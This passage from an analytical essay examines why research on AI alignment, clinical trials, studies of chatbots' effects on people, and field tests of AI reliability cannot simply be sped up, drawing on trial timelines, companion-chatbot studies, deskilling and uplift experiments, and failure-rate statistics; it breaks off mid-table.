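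Soares invented these numbers to show how the argument works. He draws on the history of science as evidence that some long stretches of research must be done in sequence. He thinks general relativity and the rebuilding of algebraic geometry each required someone to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. He also thinks that fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, and that only a new generation replaces them. If alignment needs three such changes, five years of intense effort by a large field will not be enough. But he accepts that many people can study the behaviour of existing AI systems in parallel.

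One reply was that all his examples are theoretical, whereas engineering work can be divided up well, as rapid wartime progress shows. A defender of his view answered that alignment is not yet at the engineering stage, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, reportedly doubts that safety research is any harder to do in parallel than other AI research. If he is right, the need to do some steps in order is no special reason to expect safety research to fall behind. Soares's objection to mixed research would also be weaker. If building AGI also has a long serial part, only work on that part brings AGI much closer, and a safety researcher who contributes to the parallel part does less harm. Neither side has measured how serial the two kinds of research are.

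Faster AI weakens Soares's argument if the 25 years consist of thinking, because an AI working at 100 times human speed would finish in three months. He expected at most a handful of years between early AGI and the point of danger, but at that speed an AI could do 500 years of thinking in five years. For this to work, the AI would have to be good at inventing concepts, and people would need some way to tell whether its answers were right. If researchers had to test each new set of concepts on a newly trained model, changing concepts three times would take at least nine months of training runs.

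Researchers could test the disagreement on past work by listing advances in safety and in the rest of AI, then counting how many on each list work only in combination with an earlier one. Advances that work separately could have been found at the same time.

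## Why do studies of people take months or years?

A study of people can take years even when it needs only one round. Researchers must get permission, find participants, wait while they experience whatever is being studied, and then analyze the results. Clinical trials, which test medical treatments on people, are the best-documented case because companies and regulators record the date of each step.

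A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase I checks safety and dose, Phase II looks for signs of benefit, and Phase III tests in a larger group whether the drug works. In *Drug Development*, a report for the US government, Sertkaya and Berger (2024) put the average trial size at 51 people in Phase I, 235 in Phase II and 630 in Phase III.

### Where the time goes in one trial

Getz, Smith and Kravet (2022), in *Protocol Design and Performance Benchmarks by Phase*, collected the dates of 187 trials that drug companies and their contractors ran before the pandemic. The Phase III trials had these averages:

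| Stage | Average length | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up, from the final plan to the first participant's first visit | 166 days | 12% |
| Enrolment, until the last participant's first visit | 508 days | 38% |
| Treatment and follow-up, until the last participant's last visit | 462 days | 34% |
| Close-out, when staff check and lock the data | 57 days | 4% |
| Analysis and report | 148 days | 11% |

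The stages add up to 1,341 days, or about three years and eight months. Whole trials averaged about 10% longer than this sum, probably because some companies did not supply every date. These figures are rough because the companies chose which trials to submit and lengths varied widely.

Biology limits the trial's speed mainly in the third stage, which takes about a third of the time. Most of the rest is spent on administration and finding participants. If AI eliminated the time needed for start-up, close-out and reporting, the trial would still take 970 days, making it only 1.4 times faster. If enrolment were also instant, the trial would be 2.9 times faster.

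Studies are slow to start mostly for administrative reasons, and start-up has been getting slower. Phase III trials took 163 days to start in 2011–2015 and 211 days in 2016–2021, according to CenterWatch's *Phase 3 Trials Significantly Rising in Complexity, Says CSDD*. *Streamlining and cycle time reduction of the startup phase of clinical trials* traces one hospital's start-up time of almost 25 weeks to a shortage of staff, an ethics board that met irregularly, and departments that had no deadline for approving the plan.

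AI can draft the forms for ethics approval, but someone still has to convene the committee. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe ethics approval as currently the most human-centred part of biomedical research. New rules could speed up trials more than AI-drafted forms. In Australia, most early trials can begin after an ethics committee approves them and the regulator is notified, whereas US trials also need to go through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo reports that Australian sites start giving people drugs about twice as fast as US sites, though this estimate comes from informal interviews with industry leaders.

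Recruitment is the longest stage. Companies can pay for more clinics and staff, and AI can search medical records for suitable patients, but enough of those patients have to exist and agree to take part. The usual enrolment time rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 months in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Companies seem to allow for slow recruitment when they plan. In *Benchmarking Site Activation and Patient Enrollment* (2024), most studies enrolled more people than planned, and timelines were shorter than expected.

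Enrolling fewer people shortens a study less than one might expect. Tufts CSDD, a university centre that studies drug development, found that adaptive trials, which change their design as results come in, enrol 45% fewer patients but finish only 86 days sooner. *Short-course radiation followed by mFOLFOX-6 plus avelumab for locally-advanced rectal adenocarcinoma* describes a planned trial of 44 patients that allowed 18 months for enrolment and three years for follow-up.

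Recruitment might be much easier for the chatbot study. A company with millions of users could invite a thousand of them in a day, though the fixed wait would remain.

Studies of people take months or years because participants have to be exposed to the treatment or product for as long as the question requires, the effect may take further time to appear, and researchers then have to keep measuring to learn whether it lasts. A more sensitive test might detect an effect earlier. A regulator might also agree to decide after one year instead of two, but it would then not know what happens in the second year.

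A trial of talking therapy for people with psychosis had all these delays. The schedule in *Cognitive behavioural therapy versus supportive therapy for persistent positive symptoms* runs from March 2005 to October 2012:

- Grant application and preparation took two years.
- Recruitment took almost three years, because some centres had too few patients who were willing to take part.
- Treatment lasted nine months for each patient.
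- Follow-up lasted another 24 months.

Each patient took part for 33 months, but the whole study took more than seven and a half years. Even if preparation and recruitment had been instant, the study would still have taken 33 months.

AI can help most with the analysis at the end. The plan for the rectal cancer trial allowed seven months between the last patient's last visit and the final report, and much of that time is for checking, statistics and writing. But close-out and reporting together make up only 15% of the average Phase III trial's duration.

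### From one trial to an approved drug

Sertkaya and Berger estimate that Phase I takes 27.8 months on average, Phase II 34.0 and Phase III 38.0, followed by 16.2 months for FDA review. These stages would take 116 months if each began only after the previous one ended. But companies already overlap the phases, and a Phase II study typically begins 16.6 months after Phase I starts. Accounting for overlap in the later phases as well brings the total down to about 86 months. Overlap therefore already saves about two and a half years, which leaves less time for AI to save by overlapping the phases further.

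Drug development also pauses between trials while companies raise money, prepare the next study or decide whether to continue. These gaps totaled 17 months per drug in 2024, down from 32 in 2022, according to research by IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials, reported by Business Wire. They grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Brian O'Dwyer, an IQVIA executive, thinks AI may be most valuable here, by helping companies decide and prepare earlier. IQVIA sells such services, but his argument is reasonable because companies aren't waiting for patients' bodies to respond during these gaps.

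Shorter trials do not guarantee a shorter programme. *Evolution of drug development* (Aitken, 2024) shows that trials became shorter from 2014–2018 to 2019–2023, but the gaps between them grew.

Faster regulatory review would save only a modest amount of time. Drugs that won US approval in 2014–2018 had spent an average of 89.8 months in clinical testing and 11.7 months in review, so instant review would have cut the total by 12%, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Applying Pre-Pandemic Benchmarks to Assess Future Speed Strategies* (2020). The FDA's expedited programmes made review about 45% faster, but clinical testing for those drugs was only about four months shorter.

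The median time from Phase I to approval was 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 years in 2024, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development From First in Human to Approval* (2026). This is weak evidence about what AI can do, because a drug approved in 2025 after ten years entered its first trial around 2015. The mix of trials also affected the figures. Cancer trials enrolled patients faster than before, but they were still slow to enrol and made up a larger share of all trials, so the average enrolment time rose.

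### Waiting for events

Some trials end on a fixed date, while others continue until enough events, such as deaths or heart attacks, have happened. More than 80% of the cancer trials that Getz and colleagues studied were of the second kind, compared with 9% of the others. The basic arithmetic for these trials is:

expected events = people × yearly rate × years

If an event happens to 1% of people a year, a study that needs 100 events can follow 10,000 people for one year or 40,000 for three months. With only 1,000 people, it needs ten years. (Real studies take longer because participants join gradually.)

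The number of events needed depends on how large the effect is. For two equal groups, a standard approximation is:

events needed = 42 ÷ (ln r)²

A study comparing people with and without a treatment needs about 42/(ln r)² events, where r is the event rate with the treatment divided by the rate without it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 42 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The study needs about 88 events if the treatment halves the rate, but about 840 if it cuts the rate by a fifth. With 10,000 people and an overall rate of 1% a year, the first study takes 11 months and the second more than eight years.

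More people help only if events can happen from the start. Suppose a harm appears only after two years of exposure, and then affects 1% of people a year. The wait becomes:

total wait = delay + events needed ÷ (people × yearly rate)

A study of 10,000 people would take three years to collect 100 events, and a study of 40,000 would take two years and three months. Even a study of a million people would take two years and four days. A study that stopped after one year would find no harm, and a larger sample would only make the researchers more confident in that misleading result.

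### Better drugs do not automatically mean faster trials

Amodei suggested in an interview that trials might take only a year as AI gets better at designing drugs. Teslo replied that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. About 10% of drugs that enter clinical trials succeed. If ten drugs started ten-year trial programmes today, about one would win approval. If AI raised the success rate to 50%, about five would, but patients would still wait ten years for them.

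Better drugs could save time in two ways, though neither makes the body respond sooner. A company that tests one candidate after another would need fewer attempts before its first success. A trial of a drug with a larger effect also needs fewer events to detect that effect, which supports Amodei's point about drugs that barely work.

Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, is Teslo's best example. An experiment on rats predicts unusually well which drugs will work in people, so 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8% across diseases. But researchers have to wait until enough participants break a bone. They typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion per trial. Only two candidate drugs remain in late-stage development, mainly because of that expense.

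Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, sees no effect of AI on the overall speed of drug development yet. However, Roland reports that 75% of small companies' AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase I, substantially more than comparable programmes without AI. In Phase II they did about as well as the others, and too few have finished Phase III to judge. The number of programmes is small, so the 75% could change considerably as more results come in.

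Success rates may also be slow to improve. Teslo points out that AI models are trained mostly on data from animals and cells in dishes, which don't reliably show how people will respond. Better predictions would need more human data, which comes from the trials themselves. She therefore wants more small, early trials, run mainly to learn how a drug behaves in the body.

### The COVID-19 vaccine trials

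The testing of the COVID-19 vaccines is the strongest example of speeding up studies of people. Phase III vaccine trials usually take around three years, but Pfizer and BioNTech had their main result less than four months after they began enrolling people in theirs.

The companies combined all three phases in a single study plan, which began on 29 April 2020, according to *Vaccine Development against COVID-19*. This meant they did not have to finish one study, design another and apply again. The large final stage began three months later, on 27 July.

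Enrolment was far faster than usual. About 43,400 people joined between 27 July and 14 November, according to *RNA-Based COVID-19 vaccine candidates with clinical phase trials in progress*, or almost 400 a day. The average Phase III trial in Getz and colleagues' data enrolled little more than one person a day. *From Bench to the Clinic* records that the companies used 152 sites, less than twice the Phase III average of 82. The larger difference was that each site enrolled about 290 people instead of seven. Healthy adults were eligible, and a great many wanted to take part.

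Some waiting remained because participants received two doses 21 days apart, and the researchers counted only infections that began at least seven days after the second dose. No participant could therefore contribute to the main result until four weeks after their first dose.

*Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* reports that, among participants with no sign of earlier infection, 8 people given the vaccine fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 162 given a placebo. The vaccine therefore prevented about 95% of cases. The 170 cases are almost twice the 88 needed to detect a treatment that halves the risk, so the trial could have detected a much weaker vaccine just as quickly.

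Cases accumulated quickly in Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine trial because the virus was spreading so widely. *Efficacy and Safety of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine* (Baden, El Sahly and colleagues, 2020) reports 185 cases in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group, among 30,420 participants. People in the placebo group fell ill at a rate equivalent to 5.65% per year. At that rate, the group's 15,210 people produce 185 cases in an average of 2.6 months of observation each. At 1% a year they would have needed 15 months, and at 0.1% about 12 years. Researchers cannot choose this rate unless they deliberately infect volunteers, as in a challenge trial.

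Both vaccines had emergency authorisation in the United States by 30 December 2020. Money, willing volunteers, cooperative regulators and overlapping phases helped. A study of a rare or slow harm could have the same advantages, but cases would appear more slowly than they did in the vaccine trials.

The Pfizer trial had a median of two months of safety data when the companies published its results, according to the NHS's *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine*. Researchers did not yet know how long protection would last, whether vaccinated people could still pass on the virus, or how well the vaccine worked in children and pregnant women.

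The trial was also too small to rule out very rare side effects. If none of n people suffers a particular harm, researchers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. About 21,700 people received the Pfizer vaccine in the trial, so even if none of them had suffered a given harm, the trial would have shown only that it affected fewer than about 1 in 7,200 people. That limit would apply only to harms that appeared while participants were being observed.

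According to 2 Minute Medicine, Moderna planned to follow its participants for two years. But once the vaccines were authorised, it was hard to justify leaving the placebo group unvaccinated. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* notes that vaccinating this group ruled out a long-term blinded comparison, in which participants do not know which injection they received. *Efficacy of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine at Completion of Blinded Phase* (El Sahly, Baden and colleagues, 2021), the final analysis of Moderna's blinded phase, uses data only up to 26 March 2021. The early results saved lives, but acting on them ended the comparison that could have most reliably answered questions needing longer follow-up.

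### Drop-out and ageing

Long studies lose participants. In the Phase III trials that Getz and colleagues studied, 67.6% of enrolled participants completed the trial. The completion rate for Phase II and III trials together was 80% outside cancer research and 31.4% in cancer trials, partly because cancer patients often leave when their disease gets worse.

The longer a study runs, the more participants it loses. If it loses 10% of its remaining participants every year, 1,000 people become 810 after two years and about 350 after ten. Researchers can enrol extra people to allow for this, pay participants to stay, or ask them fewer questions. AI could send reminders and find people who have moved.

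Recruiting extra participants does not solve the problem if the people who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people in the chatbot study become lonelier. If half of them and a tenth of the other 700 stop answering, the researchers will find 150 lonelier people among the 780 who remain, or 19% instead of 30%. A study ten times as large would also find 19%. Statistical corrections can help, but they depend on assumptions about the people who left, and AI cannot check those assumptions without some information about those people.

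Studies that depend on people ageing take even longer. Researchers need ten years to learn how using a chatbot from the age of eight affects people at eighteen. They could compare today's eight-year-olds with today's eighteen-year-olds, but the two groups grew up with different technology, schools and events, so differences between them may have nothing to do with age. Old records can sometimes replace the wait if people have already had the exposure for long enough, but nobody has used a product released last year for ten years.

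Teslo's extreme example of slow studies is trials of treatments for ageing itself, which Amodei also singled out. She says the cost of following large numbers of people for decades has discouraged companies from trying.

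## Which questions about AI's effects on people need long studies?

A long follow-up is worth the wait only if the answer depends on how long people have been exposed to AI. That is probably true of three groups of questions: whether people become emotionally dependent on chatbots, whether they lose skills or never learn them, and what AI enables novices to do. Most experiments so far have lasted between an hour and three months, and the year-long evidence comes from surveys.

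### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Several teams have run shorter versions of the chatbot study. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

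On average, participants finished slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could have caused both changes. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how much time to spend. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for events during the study. Someone whose closest friend moves away in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, even though the chatbot didn't cause the loneliness.

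Random assignment allows a fair comparison between the versions of the chatbot, but the main analysis weakens it. Voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users after the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting. But people spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, so the version partly determined the time. The adjusted analysis therefore compares people with equal usage rather than the randomly assigned groups.

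*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games as a control. It found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, but that perception was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference.

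The trial was too small to rule out modest effects. A simple comparison of two groups of about 90 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another). Adjusting for people's starting scores makes it possible to detect smaller effects, but an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would still probably go undetected.

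*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger British experiment that gives the best view of how the effects change over time. The researchers modified an AI model to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

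In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. At that rate, it would have vanished about two weeks after the trial ended. Over the same month, participants became sadder about conversations ending, and more so with the warm versions, although much of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. For 23% of participants, attachment grew while enjoyment fell. The warm versions did no more for emotional or social health than the cold ones.

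A one-day study would have missed some of this. A single conversation with a warm version had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later, but after four weeks of conversations, that interest was about 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. The month-long trial could not show whether attachment then fades, levels off or keeps growing, which a regulator would want to know.

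Two recent studies followed people for a year. One, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and those who did had lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person.

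These links were small. More intensive use at the start predicted lower well-being later only indirectly, through continued use, and a difference of one standard deviation in intensity predicted a drop of about 0.03 standard deviations in well-being. The researchers asked about time spent with other people only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether people withdrew from others because of the chatbot or turned to it after withdrawing. The survey also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the platform used to recruit them. Heavier users were less likely to return, and unhappier people were more likely to. The researchers corrected for this statistically, though any such correction has limits.

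More frequent surveys help establish which change came first. Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). When they measured emotional isolation with a single question, increased use of chatbots for company predicted more isolation later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a change in connection. Dunn, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, considers the possible harm from chatbots the more surprising and important finding, but it is also the less certain one because it depends on a single question.

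| Study | People | Length | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | Versions of ChatGPT, assigned at random |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 21 days | Replika and word games, assigned at random |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Five levels of warmth, assigned at random |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182, then 439 | About 12 months | People who chose to use chatbots more or less |
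| Folk and Dunn | Over 2,000 | 12 months | Changes in use and in loneliness |

The trials can show cause over about a month. The surveys cover a year but can show only correlations, so no study in the table shows cause over a year. A longer trial could do this by randomly offering some people a companion subscription and others something of equal value, then following both groups whether or not they used what they got.

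Evidence about children is much thinner. Kirk, Zhang, Guingrich and their colleagues all recruited adults. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had tried an AI companion and 13% used one daily. A single survey can show how many teenagers use AI companions, but not how the companions affect them. De Freitas thinks adolescents may be especially vulnerable because their social sensitivity develops faster than their impulse control.

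Studies of adults are a poor substitute for studies of children, because adults already know how to make friends. A 13-year-old is still learning, and any effect of a companion chatbot on that learning might not be visible until adulthood. Ethics committees may also be reluctant to let researchers randomly assign children to use one. Researchers could more easily follow children who already use a companion chatbot, or help some families limit its use and see what changes.

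### Losing a skill and never learning it

A doctor who has used AI for years may get worse at working without it, and a student who has always used AI may never learn to do the work alone. Researchers can study the doctor by comparing performance before and after AI arrived, but the student has no earlier level of skill to compare with.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) is the best-known workplace study of skill loss. It compared colonoscopies, camera examinations of the bowel, that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

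A drop of that size within three months would be worrying because the doctors were experienced. But this was not a randomised trial, so the centres may have seen different patients in the second period, or doctors may have been busier. Three months is also too short to tell whether the loss would continue, stop or reverse if doctors regularly practised without AI. Testing the same doctors on the same recorded examinations every few months would separate a change in their skill from a change in their patients.

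For learning, the controlled studies are shorter still. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Students with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on the exam that followed, when they no longer had it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

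Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar coding tool in a single session. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test immediately afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The assistant did not make its users significantly faster. Programmers who asked it for explanations tended to score higher than those who had it write the code, although they had chosen how to use it.

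Both experiments show that people can finish a task with AI and learn less from it, but not how much less they would know after several years. Students might notice that they are falling behind and change how they study, which would shrink the gap. Or each topic might depend on the one before, so that a small gap in the first term becomes a large one by the third year. A single session can't distinguish these possibilities because their results would differ only over a school career.

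Some studies must last as long as the training they examine. If a medical specialty takes five years to learn, researchers who randomly assign new trainees to learn with or without AI must wait five years to compare finished specialists. They can test the trainees every year, but a group that scores lower in the first year may only be learning things in a different order.

Losing a skill may not matter if people will never need it without AI, but it matters more if they have to take over when the AI fails or judge whether its work is right. A study should therefore measure both how well people work alone and how well they catch AI errors.

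### What AI enables novices to do

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Governments and AI companies are particularly interested in biology, because they want to know whether AI could help an untrained person do dangerous work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a set of laboratory tasks, about half with AI and the internet and the rest with the internet only. On the main outcome, 5.2% of the AI group (four people) succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (five people).

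With so few successes, the main result is very imprecise and is compatible with AI either doubling or halving the chance of success. The researchers therefore also pooled results across the separate tasks, and estimated that people with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval for this secondary estimate is 0.74 to 2.62 times. Based on this trial, mid-2025 models probably did not give people like these a very large uplift, but they may have given a moderate one.

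Uplift looks larger in studies that people complete at a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one in which 57 novices answered 4.16 times as accurately with AI. It also lists a trial by Anthropic in which the gain was 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the earlier studies on the list, from 2024, found no significant uplift. Models had improved by the later studies, but the tasks and participants also differed, so the list does not measure progress.

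Practical skill may explain part of the gap between computer and laboratory results. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. In their pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, three of five novices with AI finished a harmless task at the first attempt, compared with one of five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. They recommend observing closely where people get stuck, because such studies will rarely be large enough for firm statistical conclusions.

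A longer trial would show what novices can do after months of practice, when they have learned from their failures and become better at asking the AI questions. A determined person would have that time. In a trial of a few weeks, AI might look useless because nobody gets far enough to need its help, or very useful because it saves beginners a week of searching they would have completed anyway.

Repeating the trial matters at least as much as lengthening it, because a government needs to know about the newest models and faces the same question again with each generation. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about eight months after their trial began. AI could shorten the analysis and writing, but if the laboratory work still took from June to August, the results would at best be nearly three months behind the newest models. Using the same tasks, scoring and type of participant in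 each trial would at least show whether uplift is growing.

### When the model changes before the results arrive

Longer studies can detect more slow effects, but the AI they use is older by the time the results come out. Romero-Severson and colleagues used OpenAI's o1, which was about a year old when they published.

Newer models are generally more capable, so if an old model gave novices substantial help, a new one without better safeguards probably would too. A finding that an old model did not help them goes out of date much sooner. Findings about emotional dependence don't follow this pattern, because a company can make its next model either warmer or colder.

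One option is to study a kind of use rather than a particular model. Kirk and colleagues did this in a trial that varied only the model's warmth. They also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, which rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. On the trial's own scale, where 0 is the unmodified model and 1 is the warmest version, the typical 2025 model was at about 0.3, and attachment peaked at about 0.5. When a new model comes out, researchers can score its warmth in a few days and use the trial's results to predict how people will respond.

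That prediction assumes that warmth works the same way in a more capable model that also talks aloud and remembers years of conversation. Some evidence suggests that people's responses carry over between chatbots. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 users of AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, they began to see it more as they saw their own companions. But they may have brought expectations from those companions, and similar views of two chatbots do not guarantee similar effects on well-being.

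This reply is weak for uplift. Uplift studies measure the quality of the help a novice gets, which keeps changing even though the kind of use stays the same.

Researchers can also keep a standing panel of people whom they measure regularly, regardless of which products are on the market. If a panel started in January 2027 and a new kind of companion appeared in January 2029, the researchers would already have two years of measurements on every member. They could randomly offer the product to some members that week, without spending months on recruitment, but they would still have to wait for the effects. A panel is also expensive to maintain and loses members every year. Recruiting through a platform that people soon leave, as Zhang and colleagues did, would not be enough.

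The other option is to update the model during the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists model updates as a threat because researchers can no longer tell which system produced the result. It recommends pinning the version, so that everyone uses the same one throughout. This works for a trial of a few weeks, but a two-year trial would leave participants with a chatbot that people outside the trial had abandoned, and many would probably switch to a newer one on their own.

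A long trial can instead test access to whatever model is current. It can then show, for example, what two years of access to an up-to-date chatbot does to people, but not which model was responsible. Researchers can learn some of this by giving a model update to a random half of the group a month early and comparing the two halves during that month.

Updates to an AI can affect people. De Freitas reviews research which found that users' Reddit posts became more negative after Replika's makers removed erotic role-play and after OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. Replika users in particular wrote as though they had lost someone. A trial that uses one fixed version of a model would miss these reactions, although real users go through updates repeatedly.

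In all these designs, researchers need to record exactly which model each person used and when. Zhang and colleagues could not, because they could not see Character.AI's internal changes between September 2024 and May 2026. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state the exact version they tested. The main standard covers automated tests, and an appendix gives preliminary guidance on uplift studies, but recording the version would also help later readers judge how far a human trial still applies.

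Better standards of evidence can add to the wait. The 2026 guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. A study then needs about 70% more participants to have the same 80% chance of detecting an effect. A team that recruits slowly would take longer to get its answer, which would be more trustworthy but about an older model.

### Baselines that nobody can recover

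A baseline is a measurement taken before people are exposed to the thing under study. For AI, the chance to take one is disappearing. Almost half of the participants in Fang and colleagues' trial already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week. A third of those in Kirk and colleagues' main trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year. In the Character.AI survey, half had been on the platform for more than a year at the "baseline", so their starting scores already included any harm from the first year.

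Widespread use also spoils the comparison group. People whom researchers ask to work without AI may use it anyway. If the effect is the same size for everyone who uses AI, then:

measured difference = true effect × (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the comparison group)

The number of participants needed rises with the square of the dilution. The table starts from a study that would need 1,000 people if everyone did as asked.

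| Use in the AI group | Use in the comparison group | Share of the true effect that remains | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 1,000 |
| 100% | 40% | 60% | about 2,800 |
| 95% | 75% | 20% | 25,000 |
| 95% | 90% | 5% | 400,000 |

Researchers can reduce this problem by testing people in a supervised room or by paying them to abstain, but they cannot undo earlier use. Someone who never learned to plan an essay will not acquire the skill just by giving up the chatbot. If an experienced writer gives up AI for a month, the comparison shows the effect of stopping, but not how well that person would write after ten years without it.

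The few people who still avoid AI are a poor substitute for the missing data because they differ from everyone else. In Kirk and colleagues' study, people who turned to AI for company were younger and used AI more in general. Comparing AI users with people who avoid it would mix the effects of AI with the effects of age, work and attitudes to technology. People's memories of how lonely or skilled they were five years ago are also unreliable, and simulated participants would have to be trained on the missing data.

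Old records can fill part of the gap. If a school kept pupils' handwritten essays from 2019, researchers could set today's pupils the same questions under the same conditions. The two groups would still differ in more than their exposure to AI, since the later pupils also lived through a pandemic. And few people kept records of the things that now matter most, such as how often teenagers took a problem to a friend.

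Gradual adoption offers a better comparison. Researchers can compare hospitals introducing an AI tool now with those that will introduce it next year, and the results are more reliable if the order is random. This is possible only until the last hospital has the tool.

Researchers can collect a baseline before they know how to analyse it. This year, a research team could test how well several thousand pupils write, do arithmetic and reason without AI, ask about their friendships, store the answers, and get permission to contact the pupils again. In 2030, an AI system could score those answers in ways nobody has thought of yet.

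## Which safety measures can only be tested in the field?

Some safety measures have to be used for a while in real organisations, buildings or governments before anyone can tell whether they work. Engineers can check in an afternoon that a lamp kills viruses in a sealed chamber, but finding out whether care homes with the lamp have fewer infections takes at least a winter. Measures for controlling AI systems can have the same problem, and so can the AI systems themselves.

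### How long does an AI have to run without failing?

Suppose a company wants to show that an AI agent ordering supplies for hospitals will have a serious failure less than once in 1,000 system-months, where one system-month is one copy of the agent running for one month. The rule of three, which gave the limit on rare vaccine side effects, puts the 95% upper bound on a failure rate at about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. The company therefore needs about 3,000 system-months without a serious failure.

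The rule follows from a short calculation. If the agent fails with probability p each month, the chance of n months without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3/n, that chance is about 5%. If p were higher than 3/n, the agent would very probably have failed at least once during the test.

A single failure in the 3,000 months weakens the bound to about 1 in 630. The company would also repair the fault, and the repaired agent is a different system, so strictly speaking the count starts again. It also restarts with each new version. If the company replaces its model every three months, it has to run 1,000 copies to collect all 3,000 system-months in that time.

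Stricter targets need far more running time. The strictest level in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software, allows a continuously running system less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Evidence that a system meets this limit requires 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate very high reliability.

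A company can run 34,000 copies of an AI model for one year, but this provides less evidence than 34,000 independent trials, because the copies share causes of failure. A new attack might spread online, or an update to common software might cause errors in every copy on the same day. For failures like these, running 3,000 copies for one month counts as one trial.

Other failures take time to develop. The agent's stored notes may slowly fill with errors, or hospital staff who checked every order in the first weeks may stop checking. The table shows three ways to collect 3,000 system-months. The middle column assumes a 10% chance each month of an event that makes all copies fail together.

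| How the company collects 3,000 system-months | Chance that the test misses the shared event | Bound on failures that appear only after six months of use |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 copies for 1 month | 90% | None |
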